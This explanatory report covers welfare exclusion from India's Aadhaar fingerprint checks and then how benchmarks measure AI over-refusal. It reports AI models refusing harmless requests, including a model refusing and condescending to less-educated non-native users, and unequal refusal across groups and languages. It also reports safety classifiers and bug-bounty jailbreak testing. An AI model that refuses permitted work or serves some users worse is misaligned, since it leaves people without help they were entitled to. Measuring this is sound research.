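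Weight = 3,000 × ln(1,200 ÷ (1,200 − loss)) ÷ loss

| How the loss falls | Loss per affected household | Weight | Below the break-even weight of 2.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every household loses a little | 62 rupees | 2.6 | Yes |
| About 11 in 100 lose everything | 580 rupees | 3.4 | No |

The incomes are invented, but the example shows that the same average loss can pass or fail the test depending on how it is distributed. The rule may also be too mild, because it treats a month without grain as a steep fall in income and leaves out the risk of serious illness or death from hunger.

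The estimated saving may also be too high. If part of July's drop in leakage was a one-time recovery of old stock, a forecast should leave that part out. Calculating the break-even weight can't settle whether a policy is right, but it makes a ministry state how little it must value a poor family's rupee for the policy to make sense.

### The argument that hassle improves targeting

The calculation so far counts every lost benefit as harm. Some economists have argued that hassle can do good by putting off people who need the benefit least. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2018), in *Take-up and Targeting*, trace this prediction to a 1982 paper by Nichols and Zeckhauser. Suppose a benefit is worth 500 rupees and collecting it takes a day in a queue. Someone who earns 800 rupees a day will stay away, while someone who earns 200 will come. The queue screens out the better-off person without an income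 check, and the gain in targeting may be worth more than the wasted time. Behavioural economists predict the opposite, that hassle puts off the people who need the benefit most.

To test who is deterred from applying, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo ran a randomized experiment with 30,000 elderly Americans who were probably eligible for food benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program but had not enrolled. They told one group that its members probably qualified, told a second group the same and offered help with applying, and left a control group alone. Over the next nine months, 6% of the control group enrolled, compared with 11% of the informed group and 18% of the group also offered help, so information and help together raised enrollment by 12 percentage points.

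In the published version, *Take-up and Targeting* (2019), those extra people had higher net incomes and were less sick than the average enrollee in the control group. This supports the first half of the argument for hassle, since the barriers had kept out people with somewhat smaller needs.

This doesn't show that the barriers were good. Most of the people they kept out were probably entitled to the benefit under the programme's own rules. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also present evidence consistent with needier people facing larger obstacles to choosing well, such as underestimating what they would gain. If so, the neediest people who hadn't enrolled had the most to gain from help, but the help mostly brought in others.

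A study of disability benefits points the other way. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) examined what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed field offices, where staff help people apply. The number of disability recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, but applications fell by only 10%. The closures most affected people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

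Suppose 1,000 people near an office used to apply and half of them qualified. After the office closes, 900 apply and 420 qualify. Applicants fall by 100 and recipients by 80, so 80% of the people who stayed away would have qualified, compared with 50% of applicants before. Equitable Growth's *Who loses disability insurance when it’s harder to apply?* draws the same inference from an earlier draft with slightly different figures.

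The calculation assumes that people who still applied were as likely to be approved as before. But some of the missing recipients may have applied and been refused because overworked staff gave them less help with their forms. This is a real possibility, since Deshpande and Li found that crowding at neighbouring offices mattered more than longer journeys or a lack of information. Either way, the closures kept benefits from people who met the programme's standard.

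The two studies concern different programmes and barriers, so they need not conflict. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the model behind the 1982 argument can give the opposite result if applying is harder for people with lower ability, for example because it takes mental effort rather than time. A well-paid person loses more earnings by waiting in a long queue, but a confusing form is harder for someone who reads badly.

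The argument that hassle improves targeting fits fingerprint checks poorly. A person with worn fingers cannot show greater need by trying harder, because effort will not make the print match. In Jharkhand, the families with no linked number were poorer and less educated than other families, so the fingerprint readers mainly screened out people the programme was meant to reach. An official who defends a burdensome check as good targeting should be able to show, from data collected before the check began, that the people who stopped coming were better off than those who stayed.

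### The Smartcards of Andhra Pradesh

A good backup route can let people receive their benefits even when a scan fails. Jharkhand's backup, a one-time password, did not work for families without a phone. Andhra Pradesh's earlier Smartcard programme, which covered pensions and rural public-works wages, had much more generous backups.

In *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar randomized the order of the rollout across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people. The state gave the cards to 112 sub-districts first, starting in 2010, while the other 45 waited about two years and served as controls. As in Jharkhand, the researchers compared official payment records with what households said they had received.

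Before the reform, wages often reached workers through the same local official who reported how much work they had done, so he could invent extra days and keep the money. Under the new system, the state sent the money to a bank, which paid workers through an agent in the village. The agent did not need a live connection to check a cardholder's fingerprint and make the payment.

The state never made the cards compulsory. People without one could still get paid by hand with the old forms of identification. If a cardholder's scan failed, a trusted local official could approve the payment, or the agent could take a fingerprint on paper. After two years, fewer than half of payments went through a fingerprint check.

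Even so, the programme worked well. Muralidharan and colleagues report these changes relative to the control areas:

| Outcome | Effect of the Smartcard rollout |
|---|---|
| Delay between work and payment | 29% shorter |
| Unpredictability of the delay | 39% lower |
| Time spent collecting a payment | 19% shorter |
| Weekly earnings from public works | 24% higher |
| Leakage from public-works wages | Down 12.7 percentage points from 30.8% |
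| Leakage from pensions | Down 2.9 percentage points from 6% |

They found no evidence of added exclusion. Public-works beneficiaries saved time worth 260 million rupees, while the new system cost 240 million. Government spending on benefits did not change, so the money that officials could no longer steal went to workers and pensioners. Judging such a reform does not require a break-even weight, because beneficiaries gained and the state's budget hardly changed.

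The Smartcard programme combined two reforms, a fingerprint check and a payment point close to home. Payments became faster and more predictable for everyone in a village that switched, including people without cards, but leakage fell only for people who had enrolled. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that the local agents improved the service and the fingerprints reduced theft. This part of the analysis was not randomized, so people who enrolled early may have differed from those who did not. It also suggests a drawback of paying people by hand, since theft from people without cards continued.

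The contrast with Jharkhand still cannot isolate the effect of manual overrides, because neither experiment randomized them and the two states differed in much else:

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Cash wages and pensions | Subsidised grain |
| Check | Offline card | Mostly a live check against a central database |
| Rollout | Three to five years | Under six months |
| People without the new ID | Could still get paid by hand | Could not pass a working reader |
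| Main backup after a failed scan | Approval by an official, or a paper fingerprint | One-time password |
| Political priority | Better service | Lower spending |

With two states and at least six differences, the data fit several explanations equally well. Muralidharan and colleagues, who studied both programmes closely, make an informed judgement in emphasising political priorities, but cash may simply be easier than rice to protect from local middlemen.

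The comparison shows that a state can reduce theft without checking every payment. Andhra Pradesh cut leakage even though more than half of its payments bypassed the check, and a ministry that says any exception would ruin its fingerprint system has to explain that result.

A direct test would put the same readers in every shop and randomly assign the backup options. Some shops would offer only a one-time password, and others would also let an official approve the sale and record the reason. Researchers would measure how many refused families got their grain and how much more grain went missing.

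Such a test can be fairly small if it focuses on people likely to need the backup. Suppose the scanner refuses 5% of households, and an override would cut the share of refused households that go without grain from 60% to 30%. Among all households, that is a fall from 3% to 1.5%, and an evaluator would need about 1,530 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Among refused households alone, about 40 in each group would be enough, or somewhat more if neighbours have similar outcomes. The evaluator should choose households that the scanner refused before the lottery, because an override that encourages people to return to the shop would otherwise change who is in the sample.

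### Measuring a backup route

A rule that creates a backup route is easy to mistake for a route that works. An evaluator needs to find out who knows of it, who can use it, how long it takes and who gets through. The starting point should be everyone the gate refused, including people who went home without asking for help. Here is what might happen to 100 refused households under two kinds of backup, with invented numbers:

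| Of 100 refused households | One-time password | Official's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Know of the route | 60 | 80 |
| Know of it and can use it | 24 | 72 |
| Ask to use it | 20 | 54 |
| Get their grain the same day | 15 | 27 |
| Get their grain within the month | 16 | 48 |

The company that runs the password service would see 20 requests and 16 successes, and could truthfully report an 80% success rate, but the route worked for only 16% of the families who needed it. The official's approval worked for three times as many, though many of those families had to wait.

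The losses at each step need different remedies. The password system's biggest loss comes after people have heard of it, so a publicity campaign would help little. Muralidharan and colleagues note that few ration beneficiaries have a consistently available phone number that is correctly linked to their Aadhaar record. They also cite a poor widow in the state of Bihar who lost her Aadhaar card. Most ways of recovering the number required a registered phone or email address, and she had neither.

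Approval by an official depends more on how the official behaves, so interviewers should ask whether he was there, whether he refused anyone and whether he wanted money. In Krishna district in Andhra Pradesh, the state let village revenue officers approve transactions when the technology failed. The Center for Global Development also surveyed 556 beneficiaries of three welfare programmes there. In that survey, 2% reported losing rations because of a technology failure, but the researchers said officials resolved these problems quickly. About 5% of pensions stopped temporarily during the transition. Krishna is the state's richest district, so the same arrangement might work less well elsewhere.

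Overrides can also enable theft, because a dealer who can approve his own exceptions could record sales to people who never came. An evaluator should therefore visit a random sample of households with recorded overrides and ask what they received. A shop with many elderly customers would also have a high override rate, so a high rate alone doesn't prove theft.

Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for these measurements because they don't show whether people got their grain. In a 2019 national survey, 67% of people who had been excluded from a service because of Aadhaar problems still said they were satisfied with Aadhaar. They may support the system because they believe it reduces fraud, or they may be used to difficulties with government services.

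Complaints can mislead too. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials who had lost income from the public-works programme drew attention to every malfunction, and the government nearly scrapped the Smartcards. In Jharkhand, many officials thought activists were exaggerating real exclusion. A random sample of beneficiaries would have been more informative in both states.

Phone calls are a cheap way to reach such a sample. In Telangana, Muralidharan and colleagues tested monitoring a programme by calling its beneficiaries, and found that this significantly improved the delivery of benefits. But a phone survey misses people without phones, the same people a one-time password cannot help. Home visits to a smaller sample would fill that gap.

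The results should be reported separately for the groups the gate refuses most often, because a backup may work worst for them. Verification programmes for AI users can have the same problem, because they can require an institutional affiliation that the refused user does not have.

Even a perfect backup for the fingerprint check would not prevent exclusion for other reasons. The 2019 survey found that Aadhaar-related problems had excluded 1.5% of respondents from rations, while other problems had excluded 3.2%. For public works, the figures were 1% and 31%. The figures rely on people's own accounts of why they were refused, so the split is approximate. An evaluator who reports only the total could blame a good backup route for exclusion unrelated to the fingerprint check.

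### India's new rules for cooking gas

On 1 October 2026, India began requiring fingerprint checks for subsidised cooking gas. A government notification of 14 October allows people to use other documents when authentication fails.

The case for an identity check is stronger for cooking gas than for Jharkhand's grain. Muralidharan and colleagues review economist Prabhat Barnwal's study of an earlier reform that paid the gas subsidy into bank accounts linked to Aadhaar numbers. The government introduced the reform across 89 districts in six phases, then unexpectedly withdrew it. While it was in force, purchases of subsidised gas by eligible households fell by 11% to 14%. After the withdrawal, purchases recovered and black-market fuel prices fell by 13% to 19%, which is consistent with subsidised gas flowing back to illegal sellers. The fall in purchases was largest among heavy buyers, which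 suggests that fake accounts had been an important source of theft.

Barnwal had no household records of receipts to compare with the official sales data, so some of the drop may have come from real families losing access, especially those who bought little gas. The study also tested linked payments rather than a fingerprint check. If linking has already removed most fake accounts, a fingerprint check can save only what linking missed, while its false refusals will be an additional cost.

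Accepting other documents avoids the main weakness of Jharkhand's password, which is that it requires a phone. It won't help a person like Chander, who had no other identification. It may also fail someone who cannot travel to a fingerprint reader, if officials require a failed scan before accepting a document.

*Report on 2 day consultation on Aadhaar* (June 2026), from LibTech India, a research group that campaigns on welfare delivery, describes persistent exclusion from public works, pensions, rations and payments to farmers. It attributes this to biometric failures, faulty infrastructure and poor handling of complaints. This kind of field evidence cannot establish a rate, but it gives reason to check how the rule works in practice, since a right to use another document helps little where nobody deals with complaints.

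Evaluators of the cooking-gas rule should count refills rather than household-months, because a family that uses little gas may not need a cylinder every month. If such a family stops buying, evaluators might not notice for several months, and by then the family may have gone back to cooking with firewood. They should compare each household's current gap between refills with its usual gap before October, and visit the households whose gap has grown unusually long.

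## Measuring which users AI assistants wrongly refuse

An evaluator of a ration shop can visit households from a list of those entitled to rations. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable list of its users, so most tests of over-refusal use a list of questions instead. These tests can show that a model refuses too many harmless requests, but they usually can't show which users would make those requests.

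### From harmless prompts to a refusal rate

An over-refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmless prompts that look harmful. For example, a crude filter might react to the word "kill" in "How do I kill a process that has frozen my laptop?" The evaluator sends each prompt to a model, judges which replies are refusals, and divides the number of refusals by the number of prompts. This gives a false refusal rate per prompt rather than per person.

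Researchers now often use language models to write the prompts. For health questions, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, worked in four steps:

1. They collected 2,306 harmful health prompts from public datasets.
2. They had the AI model Kimi-K2 rewrite these into harmless requests that still looked risky, which produced 39,886 prompts.
3. They had seven AI moderators check each prompt, and kept the 31,920 that at least four moderators judged harmless.
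4. They ran 30 models on the prompts and built a "Hard" set of about 1,000 that ten or more models had refused.

GPT-5 refused 66.8% of the prompts in the Hard set, and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. These figures are useful for comparing the two models, but they don't estimate how often a patient would meet a refusal, because the set includes only prompts that at least a third of the same 30 models had already refused. Some of the refusals may also have been right, since a prompt could stay in the set even if three of the seven moderators called it harmful.

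*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) makes tighter comparisons. Its 141 biology prompts form 47 matched triples, each setting the same protein-design task for three different targets. In one triple, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a human protein in the first prompt, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second, and to a staphylococcal toxin that the US government controls in the third. If a model helps with the first and refuses the third, the target is the likely reason, because the task hasn't changed.

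In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues ran 19 models on every prompt five times. Three AI judges, chosen so that none graded a model from its own company, sorted the replies into five classes, from full compliance to no usable response. Across all three kinds of target, including some that a developer might have good reason to restrict, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. On the human proteins alone, where a refusal is plainly wrong, they ranged from 0% to 91.5%. Six models refused about a third or more of these benign prompts, and the other 13 refused 6% or fewer.

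The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse, which ask for help making something more harmful and give no medical or defensive purpose. The share of prompts that seven of the models refused was:

| Model | Human protein | Dangerous microbe | Toxin or controlled pathogen | Should always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
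| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Weidener and colleagues argue that a model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to its safety. They prefer *Youden's J*, the refusal rate on the riskiest targets minus the rate on the human proteins. J is 1 if a model refuses all of the riskiest targets and none of the human proteins, and 0 if it refuses both at the same rate. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, though it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Kimi K2.6 refused the most but scored 0.04. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused all the riskiest prompts, and version 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign ones, so its score fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

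But J counts every refusal in the toxin column as correct, even though those prompts had a legitimate research setting. Someone who wants a protein that binds a toxin may be designing an antidote. If such requests deserve an answer, wrongly refusing them raises a model's J. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores only 0.13, yet it refused 96% of the prompts that every model should refuse and only 3.8% of the benign ones. That is nearly as good as Grok. The two models differ mainly in how they treat the cases in between, where people disagree about the right answer.

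The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Across all 19 models, 20% of replies to benign prompts were refusals. Another 18% helped but left out something substantive, so counting these as refusals would raise the rate to 38%.

The margins of error are probably also too narrow. The published interval for Opus 4.7 on benign prompts, 70.8% to 81.6%, was calculated as if all 235 replies were independent, but they are answers to 47 prompts, each repeated five times. If the model responds to a prompt the same way each time, the effective sample size is 47 and the margin is about 12 points either way instead of five.

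### One benchmark score, many kinds of user

A benchmark's average describes a user only if that user asks the same mix of questions. Anthropic's four models in RefusalBench refused 43.8% of the benign prompts on average. But they refused 10.1% when the task was to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% when it was to design an enzyme. (Nearly all their refusals carried the same stated reason, which suggests a filter working alongside the model.) Consider two laboratories that study only harmless human proteins:

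| | Structure questions | Enzyme questions | Expected false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 90% | 10% | 17% |
| Laboratory B | 10% | 90% | 76% |

Neither laboratory would learn much from the 43.8% average. A benchmark with no data about users could still help each laboratory if it published the refusal rate for every type of task and the laboratory knew which types of task it requested.

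Refusals can also depend on the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that developers add when they build a product on a model and that the user doesn't see. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on 36 questions and five models. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 27 to 87 points. Two people who ask the same model the same question through different apps may therefore have very different chances of being refused.

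AI companies publish their own refusal tests in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) charts over-refusal for Astra and two earlier OpenAI models, and concludes that Astra is both safer on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones. The chart doesn't break down the results by language or user group. OpenAI ran these evaluations without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, and it warns that the error rates come from deliberately difficult cases and don't represent ordinary use.

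A breakdown by user would be particularly useful for Astra, because OpenAI trained it to apply different standards to different people. It can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, and it applies stricter limits to anyone known or predicted to be under 18. An adult mistaken for a teenager may get false refusals that other adults don't, and a single refusal rate for the model would hide them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, so testers who report a refusal rate have to state which of the two they used.

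### User, subject and language

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an assistant serves Somalis as well as it serves other people. A Somali may ask, in English, how to treat a burn. A Canadian may ask about Somali refugees. Anyone may write in Somali. An assistant could handle one of these badly and the others well, so each needs its own test:

| Question | What the evaluator varies | What stays the same |
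|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse some users more? | Who the user appears to be | The question |
| Does it refuse questions about some groups more? | The group that the question names | The user and the rest of the wording |
| Does it refuse some languages more? | The language | The user and the meaning |

If an evaluator has a Somali user ask about Somali refugees in Somali and the model refuses, the result doesn't show whether the user's identity, the topic or the language caused the refusal. Headlines about "bias in refusals" often omit this distinction, although different people can lose out in each case. For example, a Canadian student may be left without an answer when a model refuses to discuss Somali refugees.

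### A biography before each question

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether a model's responses depend on who the user is. They put a short biography of the supposed user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. The researchers also ran the same questions without a biography as a control, and counted a reply as a refusal if the model chose none of the answers.

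| Model | No biography | Less educated, non-native English speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% refused | Almost 11% refused |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% refused | 0.03% refused |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% refused | 1.83% refused |

The biography roughly tripled Claude's refusals, from about 66 of the 1,817 questions to about 200. These were false refusals by almost any standard, because exam questions are harmless and Claude answered many of the same ones correctly for other users. In one reply, it said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". With less educated users from Iran or Russia, it avoided topics including nuclear power, women's health and the 9/11 attacks.

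GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse these users more often, but all three models gave less educated users significantly fewer correct answers than the control on the questions about misconceptions. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have missed that GPT-4 and Llama 3 gave these users worse information.

The main objection is that the biographies were unrealistic. A language model wrote most of them, and the researchers acknowledge that such models caricature the people they imitate, which may exaggerate the effect. Some of Claude's replies mocked the user in exaggerated dialect, but Claude may have been continuing the style of the prompt, and a real person with little schooling might never trigger such replies. People also seldom introduce themselves before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues answer that assistants increasingly store facts about users from earlier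 conversations, so a model may already have similar information even if the user never types a biography.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. The 11% figure is evidence that a widely used assistant once behaved this way. Applying it to a current assistant would require rerunning the test, preferably with many biographies for each type of user so that one odd biography couldn't produce the result.

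Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, seem at first to contradict this result. They tested 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, on 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also varied the task and the phrasing, and concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas. The average refusal rate ranged from 1.4% for a logic task to 14.7% for rating how offensive a text was. On the offensiveness task, it ranged from 0% for one model to 87.4% for another. Averaged over models, refusal rates varied much less between personas, from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person.

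The two studies tested different things, since a persona prompt generally tells the model whom to play, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues told it who was asking. A model that declines to judge a text "as a Black person" hasn't necessarily refused to serve a Black user. Some of the refusals that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted were replies in which the model said that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. The persona of a white person had the second-highest refusal rate, 12.3%, which suggests that many models were reacting to any mention of race.

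A particular model can still have a serious problem even though the model matters more than the persona overall, because averaging each persona over 16 models hides large effects in a few of them. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.3% of the offensiveness prompts when it had a persona and none when it didn't. The large differences between models matter most to someone choosing one, but a user whose employer has already chosen is affected by how that model treats different people. Most of the newer Llama and Qwen models in the study hardly refused at all, so the problem had become smaller in those families, though it grew between the two generations of Google's Gemma.

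### Naming a group in the request

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested how the group named in a request affects refusals. It filled 800 templates with each of 41 genders, sexual orientations, religions and nationalities, which gave 32,800 prompts. Prompts from the same template differed only in the group. Averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, the models refused most often when the prompt named Mexicans, transgender people or Jews, and least often when it named Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women or Taoists. The difference in refusal rates by gender was not statistically significant in GPT-4o.

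This is a clean design, but it doesn't measure false refusals, because every template asked for something harmful, such as an argument that a group doesn't deserve good schools. Refusing was always correct, so a lower refusal rate for a group means the model protects that group less. If a model refused 90% of such requests about Mexicans and 70% of those about French people, its false acceptance rates would be 10% and 30%. The French would be worse off, but a reader who mistook the 90% for over-refusal would conclude that the Mexicans were.

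In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts politely without changing their meaning, a harmless request that a moderator might make. Depending on the model and dataset, 3% to 32% of the replies were refusals or contained unnecessary moral advice.

They then divided each category's share of the false refusals by its share of the posts. This is the burden share described earlier, already adjusted for the size of the group. It also equals the category's refusal rate divided by the overall rate:

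(category's refusals ÷ all refusals) ÷ (category's posts ÷ all posts) = (category's refusals ÷ category's posts) ÷ (all refusals ÷ all posts)

The ratio was 1.63 for posts about nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender. If a model refused 10% of posts overall, it would refuse about 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender. (This is approximate, because one post can belong to several categories.)

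Unlike Khorramrouz and Levy, Im and colleagues used real posts, so the posts about nationality differ from those about gender in more than their target. The models refused more toxic posts more often, so if posts about nationality are more toxic on average, toxicity explains part of the 1.63. A better test would combine the two designs by making a harmless request and changing only the group's name.

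Im and colleagues also found that the false refusal rate fell from 11.8% to 1.1% when they translated English posts into Chinese, had a model clean them up in Chinese, and translated the results back into English.

### The same request in another language

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) inserted descriptions of social groups into 50 unfinished sentences, such as "A [group] is known for...", and asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete them in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the 4,900 English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili versions, although one might expect people who write in less common languages to get more false refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nothing in either language.

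The English refusals were concentrated on a few groups. The researchers report a "refusal rate" of 17.8% for "Black person", but this is probably a burden share, meaning the group's share of all 169 refusals. Each description should appear in 50 English prompts, and 17.8% of 50 is 8.9, which is not a whole number, while 17.8% of 169 is 30. If the figure is a burden share, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 prompts about a Black person, or 60%. The same calculation gives 40% for "Asian person" (reported as 11.8%) and 30% for "Jewish person" (reported as 8.9%).

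Zhang and colleagues call these false refusals because the sentences were neutral and asked for nothing harmful. That label is debatable, since a sentence beginning "A Black person tends to" invites a stereotype, and their own AI judge found stereotypes in 43% of GPT-5.2's English replies. The Swahili prompts were also machine translations with frequent errors. The study does show that GPT-5.2's refusals depended on the language, but a refusal rate of zero in Swahili could mean either that the model was appropriately permissive or that its safety training did not carry over. Telling these apart would require testing harmful prompts in Swahili.

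Medical questions leave less doubt about whether a refusal is false. The HealMed Research Team's *HealMed* (2026) includes a set of open-ended health questions in nine languages, with translations that two medical experts checked. With 400 replies per language, the refusal rates were:

| | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o refused six questions in Swahili and eight in Zulu. These numbers are small, but a gap of eight to none is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.4 refused none in 400 replies, so it either closed the gap or made it too small for this test to detect. Its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

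An assistant that never refuses a user can still give them mostly poor answers. Across the ten models the team graded, the share of answers scoring below 3 out of 5 rose from 10% in English to 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 did about equally well in common and less common languages, but all eight open-source and medical models did worse in the less common ones.

### Why each group needs both error rates

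*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the prompts in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali. One could conclude that the models' safety training fails in Somali and that developers should make them stricter in that language.

Dahir, a native speaker, then tried 50 harmless Somali prompts:

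| Model | Harmful: refused in English | Harmful: refused in Somali | Harmful: answered in Somali | Harmless: refused in Somali | Harmless: answered helpfully in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 34% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 4% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 12% | 0% |

Aya barely understood Somali, and refused 34% of the harmless prompts in that language but only 5% of the harmful ones. An evaluator who tested only the harmful prompts would conclude that it was too lenient with Somali speakers, or too strict if they tested only the harmless ones, and would miss the comprehension problem either way. Making the model refuse more readily would probably leave Somali speakers with even fewer answers without making it much safer.

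Even when a model didn't refuse a harmful prompt, it usually didn't give a harmful answer. In Somali, 91% of Aya's replies to such prompts were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Aya gave harmful answers less often in Somali (4%) than in English (17%), even though it refused far less often in Somali. But Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from zero in English to 12% in Somali, and Gemma's rose from zero to 10%.

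Llama's result also shows that a model can have a false refusal rate of zero and still rarely help. It refused none of the harmless Somali prompts but answered only 2% of them helpfully. Similarly, a ration shop can log a success for a family that got no grain. A test in a less common language should therefore report useful answers as well as refusals.

The harmless set has only 50 prompts and no English counterpart, so it can't show whether Somali speakers get more false refusals than English speakers do. An evaluator needs harmless and harmful prompts in both languages to measure that. These models are also small, and Dahir doesn't claim that the strongest assistants behave the same way.

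### Errors by the judge

Most of these studies used AI judges to identify refusals, and the judges may be less accurate in some languages than in others. When the true refusal rate is low, even small judging errors can make equal rates look different. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts in both English and Swahili. The judge catches every refusal, but it also mistakes 1% of the good English replies and 4% of the good Swahili ones for refusals. The evaluator would then report refusal rates of about 3% for English and 6% for Swahili, and conclude that Swahili speakers are twice as likely to be refused.

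Results from Zhang and colleagues give a reason to worry about this. They had their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label English social-media posts that people had already labelled for signs of stress. Its labels matched theirs for 90% of the posts in English and 82% after machine translation into Swahili. Bad translation may account for some of the drop.

A model used as a judge can also refuse to classify replies. Dahir's judge, a version of the same model, declined to classify 34 of the 800 replies because of their content, so Dahir labelled them by hand. Dahir also checked 74 other replies and agreed with the judge on all of them. This agreement is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because most of the replies were either stock refusals or obvious nonsense, and Dahir could see the judge's labels.

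Simpler methods that search for set phrases can miss hedged refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted replies that opened with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase-matching program with their AI judges on 150 replies. The two agreed on 97%, and in all four disagreements the program had missed a hedged refusal. If a model refuses one group bluntly and another politely, such a program would undercount the polite refusals. Fluent speakers can guard against both problems by labelling a random sample of replies in each language without seeing the judge's verdict.

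### What a test on real users would add

All of these studies used prompts that the researchers had written, translated or collected. Real users choose their own questions, phrase them in their own way and react when the assistant refuses. An evaluator could find out how much each of these matters by recruiting two groups of people and giving them progressively more freedom. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

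| What the two groups send | Group A refused | Group B refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical prompts, with only the user's profile different | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| The same task, in each person's own words | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Whatever they would normally ask | 2% | 8% | 6 points |

Of the six-point gap, the profile accounts for one point, phrasing for two, and the choice of questions for three. Biography studies can detect only the point due to the profile. If the three points from question choice arise because Group B asks more about medicines, the model may be treating everyone alike, but Group B still bears more of the false refusals, as the enzyme laboratory did. Retraining the model to ignore profiles would remove only a sixth of the gap.

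In such a test, the evaluator should also record whether each person eventually got what they needed. A confident writer of English may reword a blocked question and get an answer within a minute, while someone else may give up after the first refusal.

The number of people required is manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 5%, a study needs about 590 tasks per group if each task comes from a different person. If each person does ten tasks and results from the same person are mildly correlated (0.1), it needs about 1,110 tasks, or 111 people, per group.

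As with the ration shops, the evaluator should recruit them from everyone the assistant is meant to serve, including people who have stopped using it, and ask those people why they stopped.

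## Measuring who is stopped by safety classifiers and identity checks

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that more than 95% of sessions ran without interruption from the model's new safety classifiers. That week, a disease researcher reported that the classifiers interrupted almost every session on his account. Both reports can be accurate, because an average over sessions doesn't show how interruptions are distributed among users.

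### What Fable 5's classifiers block, and why

At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a copy of it. When a classifier detected one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5.

Not all users got this fallback. According to Anthropic's system card, the company's own apps switch models automatically and tell the user. When developers build products on the model through its programming interface (API), a blocked request returns a reason code and no answer by default, though developers can turn on the fallback. The same blocked question may therefore get an answer from Opus in Anthropic's app and an error message in a small company's product.

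Anthropic gave several reasons for tuning the classifiers broadly. The model could help attackers do damage they couldn't learn to do from a search engine. The same question about a software flaw can come from a defender or a thief, and thieves with money at stake will work hard to get around a narrow filter. In biology, the company had previously blocked only a small set of questions related to bioweapons, but it no longer trusted a filter that narrow. It chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus rather than delay the whole release.

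The broad cybersecurity filter held up well against attackers. In one outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests about cyberattacks, and participants in a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no *universal jailbreak*, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. To justify the extra false refusals, Anthropic would need to show that a narrower filter would have failed, and these results don't show that.

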